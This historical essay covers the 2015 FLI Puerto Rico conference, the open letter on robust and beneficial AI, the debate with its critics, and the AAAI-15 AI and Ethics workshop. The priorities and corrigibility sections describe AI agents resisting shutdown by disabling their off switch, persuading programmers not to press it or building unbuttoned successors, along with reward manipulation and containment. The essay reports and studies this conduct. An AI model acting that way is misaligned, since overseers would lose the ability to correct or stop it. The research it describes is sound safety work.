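# The AAAI-15 workshop on AI and Ethics and the AI safety events of January 2015

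## Long-term AI risk before 2015 and the Puerto Rico conference

In January 2015 two organisations brought AI researchers together to talk about what their work might do to society. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that began in 2014 and aims to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, invited about 80 people to a private conference in Puerto Rico. An open letter and a research fund came out of it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society whose annual conference is one of the field's main meetings, hosted a one-day workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas. The dates are these:

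- 2–5 January: FLI held its conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan.
- 11–12 January: the open letter, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", became public. Two early notices are CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015), dated the 12th.
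- 15 January: FLI announced that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, would give $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial.
- 25 January: the AAAI workshop met in Austin.

In *2015*, FLI's review of its own year, Conn (2015) writes that Musk announced the gift at the end of the conference, so the participants probably knew of the money ten days before the public did. Conn also cites with some pride a Washington Post article arguing that 2015 was the year the movement for beneficial AI went mainstream, and writes that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the Puerto Rico conference. How much credit the January events deserve depends first on whether that description of the field is right.

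Short-term concerns about AI involve systems that are in use or close to it, and include jobs, privacy, liability and autonomous weapons. If a self-driving car injures someone, for example, a court has to decide who pays. Long-term concerns involve systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and especially the possibility that people will be unable to correct or control them. The standard example is a factory system that is given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and turns the Earth into paperclips. The physicist Stephen Hawking, with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote in a May 2014 newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it and the long-term impact on whether anyone can.

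### The field before 2015

AAAI had already looked into the long-term question once. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Dietterich, who was AAAI's president by 2015. The members split into groups on long-term outcomes, shorter-term challenges, and ethical and legal questions. They talked for some months by email and phone and met at Asilomar, California, at the end of February 2009. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

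The resemblance was limited, as Horvitz and Selman (2009) explained in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The biologists had an urgent problem and a moratorium in force, whereas AI researchers, if anything, found the pace of their field disappointing. The chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion (a hypothetical rapid rise in capability as AI systems design better successors) and about any large-scale loss of control. The long-term group even suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention back to nearer problems.

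But the panel's members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could do technical work to estimate how likely one was. Six years later, FLI's research priorities document quoted both the panel's scepticism and its call for research. Six members joined the chairs to present the panel's highlights at a session listed in IJCAI's *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009), and *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces Stanford's century-long study of AI's effects back to the panel. So the field's leaders had considered the long-term concerns well before 2015 and judged them not urgent.

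By 2013 long-term AI risk had an audience. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, chaired a panel called "The Future of AI: What if We Succeed?" at that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Beijing. In his opening slides, *The Future of AI*, Russell called success the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last. He asked what the best and worst reachable outcomes were, whether the remedies were technical or societal, and what researchers should do now.

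Bryson (2013), one of the panellists, described the session in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*. It lasted 90 minutes, about half of it discussion, late on a Friday afternoon. The speakers half expected everyone to have gone sightseeing, but the hall was full, fuller than for many plenary talks. The speakers disagreed about whether humanity ever really faces existential threats. When one of them objected that past catastrophes had destroyed only particular groups, Bryson answered that groups were getting bigger. Thrun, who had led work on Google's driverless car, was extremely optimistic. Bryson recommended designing present-day systems so that an AI that presents itself as a person neither suffers from being subordinate nor wants to dominate. The full hall is good evidence that working AI researchers were curious about the subject, but weaker evidence that they agreed about it, given the disagreement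 among the speakers.

The argument reached a much larger public in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence*, the most detailed case that a highly intelligent machine could cause human extinction. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, quotes his reasoning. Bostrom argues, roughly, that a machine far more intelligent than people might gain a decisive advantage over them, after which the future would depend on its motives. In his view, intelligence does not by itself bring human values, and it is technically easier to build a machine whose only goal is to compute digits of pi than one that cares about human welfare. Yet even the pi machine would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. Humans are both a possible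 threat and a supply of usable atoms, so the machine could cause their extinction without any malice.

GiveWell found this plausible and worth preparing for, but listed several ways it could be wrong. The machine would have to be an agent that picks actions to maximise some score across a very wide range of domains, and narrower tools might come first and change the situation. Progress from below human level to far above it might also be slow. Chess programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

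Famous people made the point more bluntly. According to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*, Musk tweeted in August 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that it might be humanity's "biggest existential threat". *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) brought that remark to a wide readership. Hawking warned in December that AI could end humanity. Neither man was an AI researcher, and not all AI researchers agreed with them. A week after Musk's MIT remarks, Toby Walsh, the AI professor who organised the Austin workshop, replied in The Conversation that he suspected AI's biggest threat was to people's jobs. He also mentioned that the workshop was planned for January.

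Opinion inside the field was nevertheless changing. Bart Selman, who co-chaired the 2008–09 panel and spoke in Puerto Rico, recalled in his conference slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found outside warnings too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, the sentiment of "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed. His main explanation was that machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years, so existing planning and reasoning methods could finally use what a system saw and heard. He also cited the success of deep neural networks, which few had predicted, and commercial investment on a scale new to the field. This was his own impression, and he gave no survey figures. If he was right, progress in AI had begun to change researchers' minds before the FLI conference, so the conference alone cannot explain the shift.

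### How FLI set up the conference

The organisers wanted AI builders from universities and companies to meet economists, lawyers and ethicists, and they gave the AI builders the leading role. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific committee, nine of them from AI, so an AI professor who thought the subject belonged to futurists would have seen colleagues' names there. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in January 2014. Peter Norvig was Google's director of research and had written the textbook with Russell, who was also on the committee. Horvitz and Selman came from the AAAI panel, Francesca Rossi was president of IJCAI, and Murray Shanahan was a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College. The two members from outside AI were the economist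 Erik Brynjolfsson and the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI. The committee did not include Bostrom or anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian group that had worked on the long-term problem for years.

Accounts differ slightly on who funded the conference. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) credits funding and organisational support jointly to itself, CSER and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by CSER's director (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015), names FLI as organiser and FLI and Tallinn as funders. An apparently earlier version, published by the Cambridge humanities centre CRASSH, names CSER as co-organiser and Tallinn as sole funder. All three accounts list Tallinn as a funder; he had co-founded both FLI and CSER, and he also spoke at the conference.

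In the podcast episode *The Scouts*, Tegmark recalls that his invitation paired a picture of a man digging his car out of deep snow with one of the hotel beach, and asked where the recipient would rather be. The guest list in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) is more mixed than the podcast narrator's description of a gathering of "true AI believers" suggests. Bostrom's institute, MIRI and CSER were well represented, but at least eleven guests worked for Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, including the general counsel and a public policy manager. Other guests included law professors, a hedge fund partner and a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. Five members of the 2008–09 panel came: Margaret Boden, Dietterich, Tom Mitchell, David Parkes and Selman. Horvitz and Norvig were on the committee but are not on the guest list.

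### The programme

The first morning had one survey talk on each of four themes: law, economics, the creation of human-level AI, and the long-term future. A three-hour session on each theme followed over the next two days, with a few short talks and then a panel. Both full days had a long break after lunch for small-group discussion on the beach.

| Session | Speakers | Panellists |
|---|---|---|
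| Economics (3 January, late afternoon) | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika, Michael Osborne | Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson, Robin Hanson, Scott Phoenix |
| Human-level AI (4 January, morning) | Demis Hassabis, Dileep George, Tom Mitchell | Joscha Bach, Richard Mallah, Francesca Rossi, Richard Sutton |
| Intelligence explosion (4 January, late afternoon) | Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk | Shane Legg, Murray Shanahan, Vernor Vinge, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
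| Law and ethics (5 January, morning) | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff Perkins, David Vladeck | Ryan Calo, Tom Dietterich, Kent Walker |

The economics session covered short-term concerns about how to get the wealth AI could bring while limiting the damage to the labour market. The next morning's speakers discussed whether, when and how human-level AI would arrive, for instance by engineering or by copying a human brain in software. The organisers explicitly postponed the question of what goals such machines would have until the afternoon.

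That afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", covered what would probably happen in an explosion, how people could make a good outcome likelier in advance, and whether anyone could contain such a system or build a friendly one. Selman was cautious, writing that more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching but had no consensus on what to do about it. Biologists in 1975 had been able to ban certain experiments and contain others, whereas AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, already existed or had civilian uses. He thought it more promising to agree on safeguards, either provable limits on a system's behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor a running system.

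Russell had laid out the technical problem in his survey talk the day before. In *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he argued that the danger requires only competent decision-making in pursuit of a goal that differs from what people really want, not robots or malevolence. If the goal leaves out something people value, the best plan for reaching it will often push that thing to an extreme. He proposed that machines learn human preferences by observing behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, but acknowledged that this is difficult because people are inconsistent and disagree with one another.

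Russell answered colleagues who thought it would never happen with a story from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as moonshine, and the next day Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be badly wrong about timing, though not that AI researchers were wrong in 2015. Russell also insisted that the aim was to let AI research continue, and that the work "isn't 'Ethics of AI', it's common sense". According to Bryson, he had also resisted the ethics label in Beijing. He wanted safety to be part of AI research, much as containment is part of fusion research.

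Monday's session returned to present-day issues. The organisers said that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the makers would face 16,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths and get no thanks for the lives saved. They asked how the law should handle this problem, as well as military and financial systems.

Long-term risk was one of four themes and had three of the twelve hours of themed sessions. It probably carried more weight than those hours suggest, because Musk, the most famous person there, and Tallinn, who was helping to pay for the event, both took part, and because it came last on the final evening, just before the banquet. Even so, a researcher who cared only about jobs or liability had good reason to attend.

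### A meeting without a record

FLI admitted no journalists and applied the Chatham House Rule, which normally lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. FLI's version was stricter, since it promised not to share anyone's talks or statements without permission. *AI Conference* (Galef, 2015), the notice on FLI's website, is dated 11 January, six days after the guests left.

FLI said it kept reporters out so that participants could speak candidly, which is plausible given the guest list. Google's general counsel sat on the panel about liability, a subject he could hardly have discussed freely in front of the press. Researchers also had reason to worry about news coverage. The Register ran a joke about enslavement at the top of its story on the open letter, and Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) complained that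 journalists kept quoting the same doomsday remarks from Musk and Hawking. In a closed meeting, Dietterich or Mitchell could take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, or dismiss it, without being quoted in the news the next day.

The public record of the conference has large gaps. FLI posted slides for 13 of the 17 talks, and the missing ones include Musk's and Hassabis's. No record is public of the panels or the beach discussions, where disagreement would have come out. Even GiveWell, whose staff attended, referred readers who wanted the case against worrying to an online debate about Bostrom's book.

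This matters most for the claim that the conference changed minds. Conn reports that essentially everyone had signed the open letter by the end. Three days of argument may have persuaded them, or FLI may have invited people who were already leaning that way, as Selman's remarks about a shift in mood suggest for at least some of them. Nobody can tell which from the signatures alone, and people outside the room can't read what the doubters said before they signed.

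## What the open letter and its research priorities asked for

The Puerto Rico guests signed a mild public letter of four paragraphs. In the text that CSER reprinted on 11 January, the first two paragraphs describe AI as the study of systems that make good decisions, list successes such as speech recognition, and explain that even small improvements are now worth large sums. The third makes the only recommendation, for "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". The signatories also put this more plainly, writing that AI systems must do what we want them to do. The last paragraph adds that the research is timely and can start now.

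In their boldest claim, the signatories wrote that AI research had mostly developed techniques without regard to their purpose and should now also work on benefiting society. Their strongest warning was of "potential pitfalls", which they did not name. They did not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control, or ask anyone to slow AI down or regulate it, so someone who cared only about safer cars could agree with the whole letter.

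The priorities document attached to the letter is far more explicit. Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, drafted it. AI Magazine published a version that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). Its short-term part covers economics, law and ethics, and computer science. The drafters ask in what order jobs will disappear, whether anyone can define autonomy precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons, and how a driverless car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property.

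The long-term part, about a third of the main text, concerns AI that learns as broadly as people do and surpasses them at most cognitive tasks. Its last topic is superintelligence, where the drafters quote the plan for Stanford's century-long study, in which Horvitz asks whether such systems could escape human control and threaten humanity.

### Four kinds of robustness

The computer science topics in both parts come under four headings. For three of them the drafters supply a question that an engineer might ask:

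- Verification is proving that a system has certain formal properties. ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity is making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviour or consequences. ("Did I build the right system?")
- Security is preventing deliberate manipulation by people who have no authority over the system.
- Control is keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

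Verifying an AI system means proving that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Validity concerns the two ways a system with such a proof can still go wrong. The assumptions φ may be false in the real world; for example, a car proven to stop in time on dry roads may encounter ice. The behaviour may also satisfy ψ and still be unwanted.

Russell and colleagues illustrate the second case with a robot vacuum cleaner from Russell and Norvig's textbook. Its requirement ψ is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its dirt container. The best plan is to dump the dirt on the floor, clean it up and repeat this forever. The robot meets its requirement because the total dirt collected keeps rising, but the floor never stays clean. The engineer should have required the robot to keep the floor clean.

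An engineer can't catch this mistake with a proof, because the proof would have to show that satisfying requirement ψ leads to a beneficial result, and nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial". The mistake hardly matters with a vacuum cleaner, because the owner sees the mess and changes the requirement. Much of the long-term part of the research priorities is about systems that would be harder to correct.

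In the short term, verification could build on successes such as seL4, an entire operating-system kernel that programmers had already checked mathematically against its specification. AI is harder to verify because its designers only partly know its environment, and because many systems learn. Learning theory offers guarantees, typically that the error will be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. But most assume unrealistically simple conditions, such as examples drawn independently from one unchanging source, and require impractically many examples.

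The long-term problem is a system that rewrites itself or designs its successor, perhaps many times. Ideally, it would first prove that each new version is trustworthy. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove in the obvious way that another system with the same reasoning is trustworthy. The drafters did not know whether anyone could get around this.

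Validity is harder to achieve when a requirement has to cover more things. A self-driving car may need only a few simplified ethical rules that it can apply fast enough in an emergency. A powerful system acting across many domains would need something close to a full account of what people value. Russell and colleagues give the example of a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, that contains an entire body of law. Nobody could write one, and even if someone did, a literal version would work badly because lawmakers assume that people will apply the law flexibly.

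A capable enough system trained by reward might manipulate its reward signal instead of doing the task, so the drafters favoured systems that learn values from people. They also asked whether a concept that a machine has learned in familiar conditions would still hold in radically new ones, and they thought little work had been done on this question.

The short-term security section deals mostly with attacks by outsiders, and its examples are software flaws such as the Heartbleed bug of 2014. In the long-term section, the threat may also come from the AI system itself. The drafters suggest that if the problems of validity and control remain unsolved, researchers could build "containers" for systems that might behave badly outside them, and might have to design each system and its container together.

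The short-term and long-term parts differ most in how they treat control. The short-term part treats it as a matter of good design, such as how a car should hand the wheel back to its driver, and does not suggest that the car might resist. The long-term part considers systems that might. A system that selects whatever actions best complete its task, like Bostrom's pi machine, has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The drafters proposed research on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist correction, on goals with a limited scope, and on simple programs in which people could study these tendencies by experiment.

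### The case for starting early, and its critics

The drafters argued that the long-term research justified a modest investment because there was a non-negligible chance that AI researchers would reach their long-term goal in the foreseeable future. They expected that very capable systems would be hard to control and hard to give the right goals, and they thought useful work on both problems was already possible. They compared the investment to buying home insurance against a non-negligible chance of fire.

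It helps to write this as an inequality, though the drafters did not. Let *p* be the probability that human-level AI arrives, *q* the probability that it then causes a disaster if nobody has prepared, *r* the share of that risk which early research would remove, and *L* the size of the loss. Research that costs *c* is worth paying for if

*p* × *q* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

If *L* is enormous, then *p*, *q* and *r* can all be small, but none of them can be practically zero. The critics of 2014–16 mostly argued that one of them was. The insurance comparison supports only the point about small probabilities. Nobody had records for AI like the long records insurers have of house fires, and the research might achieve nothing, whereas insurers have promised to pay.

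Rodney Brooks founded Rethink Robotics and had earlier helped build the Roomba vacuum cleaner at iRobot. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that machine learning could label a picture of a cat but did not give a machine any idea of what a cat is or any intentions of its own, and that faster computers would not provide them either. He compared this to aircraft, which had existed for over a century before engineers used better mathematics to land one on a branch like a bird.

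Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, answered Brooks by name, using the story of Rutherford and Szilard to show that something declared impossible is sometimes done within hours. Brooks had also weakened his own case by citing a review of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts did no better than anyone else, and concluding that "no one knows". If no one knows, it is hard to be sure that the probability is negligible, which was all the drafters needed for their argument.

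In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, surveyed AAAI Fellows, who are distinguished members of the society, about when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied, 41% of those he asked. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni called anything over 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". If he was right, the drafters' phrase "in the foreseeable future" would be harder to defend.

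*Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016) replied that three quarters of the Fellows evidently expected superintelligence at some point, and that nobody ignores climate change just because its worst effects are decades away. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. Each Fellow had to pick one period, so the survey could not show how likely they thought an earlier arrival was.

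Etzioni also objected that the dystopian picture of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". He argued in a December 2014 article that an AI system would no more pursue its own purposes than a calculator would start its own sums. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) excerpted the article. Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, likewise saw no path from the software he worked on to software that turns evil.

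These are good replies to Hollywood's picture of AI, but they miss the drafters' argument, which doesn't depend on machines having will, consciousness or malice. The vacuum cleaner that dumps its own dirt is doing what its designers specified. Brooks observed that a Roomba does not know that people exist, and took this as evidence that malevolent AI was far away. Russell saw that ignorance as part of the problem, because a machine can do harm by failing to take something into account. A Roomba is harmless because it is weak and has an off switch within reach. So Brooks's objection depends on how soon machines will be powerful, which is again a question about *p*.

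MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) made a similar complaint about other sceptics, some of whom had probably not had time to read Bostrom's book.

In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Dietterich, then AAAI's president, and Horvitz, a former president, raised a more technical objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015). They wrote that a runaway process of self-improvement runs counter to what computer scientists know about the limits of algorithms for learning and reasoning. They did not spell out the mathematics, but a simple example shows the general idea. If a problem with *n* variables takes 2ⁿ steps, each doubling of a computer's speed lets it handle only one more variable in the same time. Polhemus (2015) reports in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* that Littman, of Brown University,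 made a related argument from NP-completeness, a property of many problems for which no fast general method is known.

These limits are a serious reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. But they also apply to human brains, so they don't show that machines must stop near the human level. Dietterich and Horvitz allowed that self-improvement might still produce significant jumps in ability. The drafters' worries about goals and control don't depend on an explosion.

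Dietterich and Horvitz agreed closely with the drafters about the underlying problem. They asked what would happen if a passenger told a driverless car to get to the airport as quickly as possible and the car took the order literally. They wrote that many stories about out-of-control superintelligence are variations on this one, in which people have failed to instruct the system correctly. To remedy this, they thought AI systems should reason about what people intend, and stop and ask when in doubt.

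Ng's best-known objection was to *r*. In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said such AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, and he did not know how to work on it productively. He was more worried about AI's effect on jobs. A year later, Fortune (2016) reported that he didn't object to committees on the subject as long as he didn't have to join one.

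Russell later replied with an analogy in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act, because the right time to start depends on how long the preparations take. This explains why a distant threat can need early work, but it only partly answers Ng, because engineers at least know what an asteroid is and roughly how to deflect one. The document's list of projects is a better answer, because researchers in 2015 could study how learned concepts generalise or build toy programs that avoid being switched off. Ng still had a point, because nobody knew whether the results would carry over to machines of a very different kind.

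The remaining question was how much effort the long-term problems deserved. Dietterich and Horvitz put near-term risks first: bugs, cyberattacks, systems that follow instructions too literally, confused handovers between people and machines, and the effects on jobs and wealth. But they also wanted computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control, even if they judged the risk very small and far off, and called for deeper study of superintelligence. This is essentially the home insurance argument, but for a smaller investment. Bart Selman, who contributed to the document, told Popular Science that the runaway scenario was a job for "a few people", who would first have to define the problem. The drafters had asked only for a modest investment, so they and their better-informed critics disagreed less than the public quarrel suggested.

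### What a signature meant

The open letter gathered signatures quickly. CSER counted over 70 on 11 January, all from AI scientists and AI safety researchers. The University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) mentioned hundreds on 14 January, and CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* soon reported more than 1,000. The editor of AI Magazine put the total at nearly 7,000 when the magazine printed the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), in its winter issue. By 2026 the letter's page on the Future of Life Institute's website showed 11,251.

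The early names are a better guide to the letter's support among AI researchers than the later totals, which include filmmakers, artists and students. The list printed in AI Magazine includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the leading figures in deep learning, as well as Etzioni, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI.

The signatories disagreed about the long term. Etzioni had published his attack on "fear mongering" a month before. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015), Bengio worried that people who believed claims of extreme danger might attack AI researchers. According to a reader's summary in the forum discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, LeCun thought human-level AI was not near and that people should talk about the risk but not act on it yet. Michael Wooldridge, another signatory and the head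 of Oxford's computer science department, wrote in *Who Speaks for AI?* (Eaton, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015) that he did not believe AI was an imminent existential risk.

In May 2015 Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* quoted four AI researchers to show that people in the field did not share Musk's fears. At least two of the four, Etzioni and LeCun, had signed the letter. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* responded with a list of researchers who did take the danger seriously, but argued that the two camps disagreed less than the competing lists suggested.

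A signature showed support for research on making AI reliable and useful, but it is poor evidence of the signer's views on superintelligence. Etzioni had his own reasons to sign. In 1994 he and Daniel Weld had written that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was some credible means of making them safe, a line that the drafters quoted in the short-term part. When Russell and colleagues wrote in the winter that nearly 7,000 people had signed "in support of the research priorities outlined here", they claimed more than the letter's wording supports. Still, the letter recommended the whole document, including the long-term part, and the sceptics evidently thought the subject respectable enough to sign publicly alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

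Many newspaper readers got a different impression of the letter. CNET's story by Statt (2015) was headlined *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*. The BBC's headline was *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, although the signatories had recommended more research and no restrictions. Its story summarised the letter fairly, then turned to Hawking's December warning that AI could end the human race. The news agency AFP's report, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), listed losing control of AI among the concerns "raised in the letter", but only the attached document discusses it.

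Popular Science accused reporters of lying about what it called a "pretty bloodless affair". Selman told the magazine that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria and draw attention to near-term problems. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, was alarmed that the coverage was almost all about superintelligence. The headlines were wrong about the letter, but the document did discuss superintelligence near the end. On the day of Musk's pledge, the magazine added a note admitting it had underplayed FLI's interest in acting on superintelligence.

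The January version of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) closes with the hope that AI will be "aligned with human interests". In the later winter version, the drafters replaced that ending with a reply to people who had called their agenda anti-AI, a description they "vigorously contest".

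## What the AI and Ethics workshop discussed and how it was connected

The AI and Ethics workshop met in Austin on 25 January 2015, two weeks after the open letter became public. *AAAI Workshop*, an entry in the dblp computer science bibliography, lists 14 papers and names Toby Walsh as editor of the proceedings. It was a small event at a large conference. AAAI held 16 workshops over two days and had planned for 25 to 65 participants at each (Albrecht, Beck and colleagues, 2015, *Reports on the 2015 AAAI workshop series*). The main programme had 539 papers from 1,991 submissions (Morris, Koenig and colleagues, 2015, *A Summary of the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*).

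AAAI also held other events that week on AI's effects on society. Morris and colleagues list the workshop alongside a tutorial on technological unemployment, an invited talk on what people will do if machines can do almost any work, and a debate on autonomous weapons, which Dietterich moderated.

### The fourteen papers

Six of the papers were about machine ethics, which is research on building systems that consider ethics when they choose actions. Marco Guerini, Fabio Pianesi and Oliviero Stock, for instance, asked whether a system may lie to persuade someone. Three other papers were about AI and society. Miles Brundage wrote about the future of work, education and leisure, Emanuelle Burton and two colleagues wrote about teaching AI ethics through science fiction, and Jennifer Seitzer's paper had a subtitle about how easy it has become to burn books.

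Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at Liverpool who spoke at the workshop, described the day in the University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics*. She wrote that nearly all the talks used Philippa Foot's 1967 dilemma about a runaway train that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, though this can hardly include the papers on long-term safety. Speakers asked whether it matters that a computer makes the decision, and whether a computer that only advises the person at the lever may lie about who is on the tracks. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson discussed a more everyday case, in which a care robot has to decide when a patient's refusal to take medicine is serious enough to tell a nurse or doctor. They proposed that the system learn from a panel of ethicists and be tested against the panel's choices.

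The other five papers were about long-term safety, as their titles suggest:

- Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, looked for ways to stop an agent that is still acquiring its values from manipulating the process that supplies them.
- Bill Hibbard wrote about agents that might corrupt the source of their own reward.
- Kaj Sotala wrote about how an autonomous AI could learn concepts safely.
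- Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a machine built to safeguard human values would need a rigorous answer to how we should arrange the particles of the universe, and that without one the future is unlikely to contain humans.
- Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, with Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute, wrote about agents that let people correct them.

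Long-term safety was a minority interest in Austin, with five of the 14 papers, but that was a larger share than the three of 12 hours it had in Puerto Rico.

### Proving that an ethical filter works

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, wanted to prove properties of a robot's ethical choices, which earlier researchers had only tested. They started from a "consequence engine" that Alan Winfield's group had built in Bristol. The engine is a separate component that intercepts the robot's choice of action. It simulates every available action, predicts what will happen to each person and to the robot, and removes the ethically worse options. The robot then picks whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

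In their example a robot is on its way to a target while a person walks towards a hole. The robot should normally avoid bumping into people, but if it gets in the way, the person may turn aside. Each outcome has a severity score of 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole:

| Robot's action | Score for the person | Score for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Keep clear | 10 | 0 |
| Get in the way | 4 | 4 |

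The filter first keeps the actions with the lowest score for people, then compares those by their score for the robot. The first step rules out keeping clear, so the robot moves into the person's path. If the programmers had put the robot's safety first, the robot would have let the person fall under the same filter. A human has to make the ethical choices by setting the scores and their ranking.

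Winfield's group had tested the engine on small, simple robots called e-pucks, some of which played the humans. The robot saved a single "human" every time, but when two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Tests like these can't rule out a bad choice in an untested situation. So Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine for a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle and applied model checking, in which software checks every possible run of a program for violations of a stated property.

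They proved that the robot always reaches its target. They could not prove that the humans never fall in, because in some runs the hole lies between the robot and the human. They instead proved the narrower claim that if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in. They also stated the filter's purpose as a formal property. If the engine selects an action that it expects to end with a human in the hole, it must expect the same of every alternative. In her account of the workshop, Dennis summarized the result as a proof that the filter works as the programmer intended.

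The proof is about the robot's beliefs, so if the simulation wrongly predicts that a person will stop before the hole, the filter can work perfectly and the person still falls in. In the priorities document's terms, this is verification, and validity remains open. The document's short-term part cites an earlier paper by Dennis on proving that a system acts correctly given what it knows. Simulating every action also takes a lot of computation, and *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a later engine, on humanoid Nao robots, that simulated only a sample of actions. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical* (2025) reviews the Austin paper among the few designs for ethical machines that come with a formal evaluation.

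### An agent that lets people switch it off

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considered a machine that, unlike the robot on the grid, is capable enough to interfere with its own safeguards. The paper assumed an expected utility maximiser, an agent that takes the action with the highest average score on its utility function. Like Bostrom's pi machine, almost any such agent has a reason to avoid being switched off. A simple program has no means of acting on that reason, but a more intelligent agent could disable its shutdown button, talk the programmers out of pressing it, or build a second agent that has no button.

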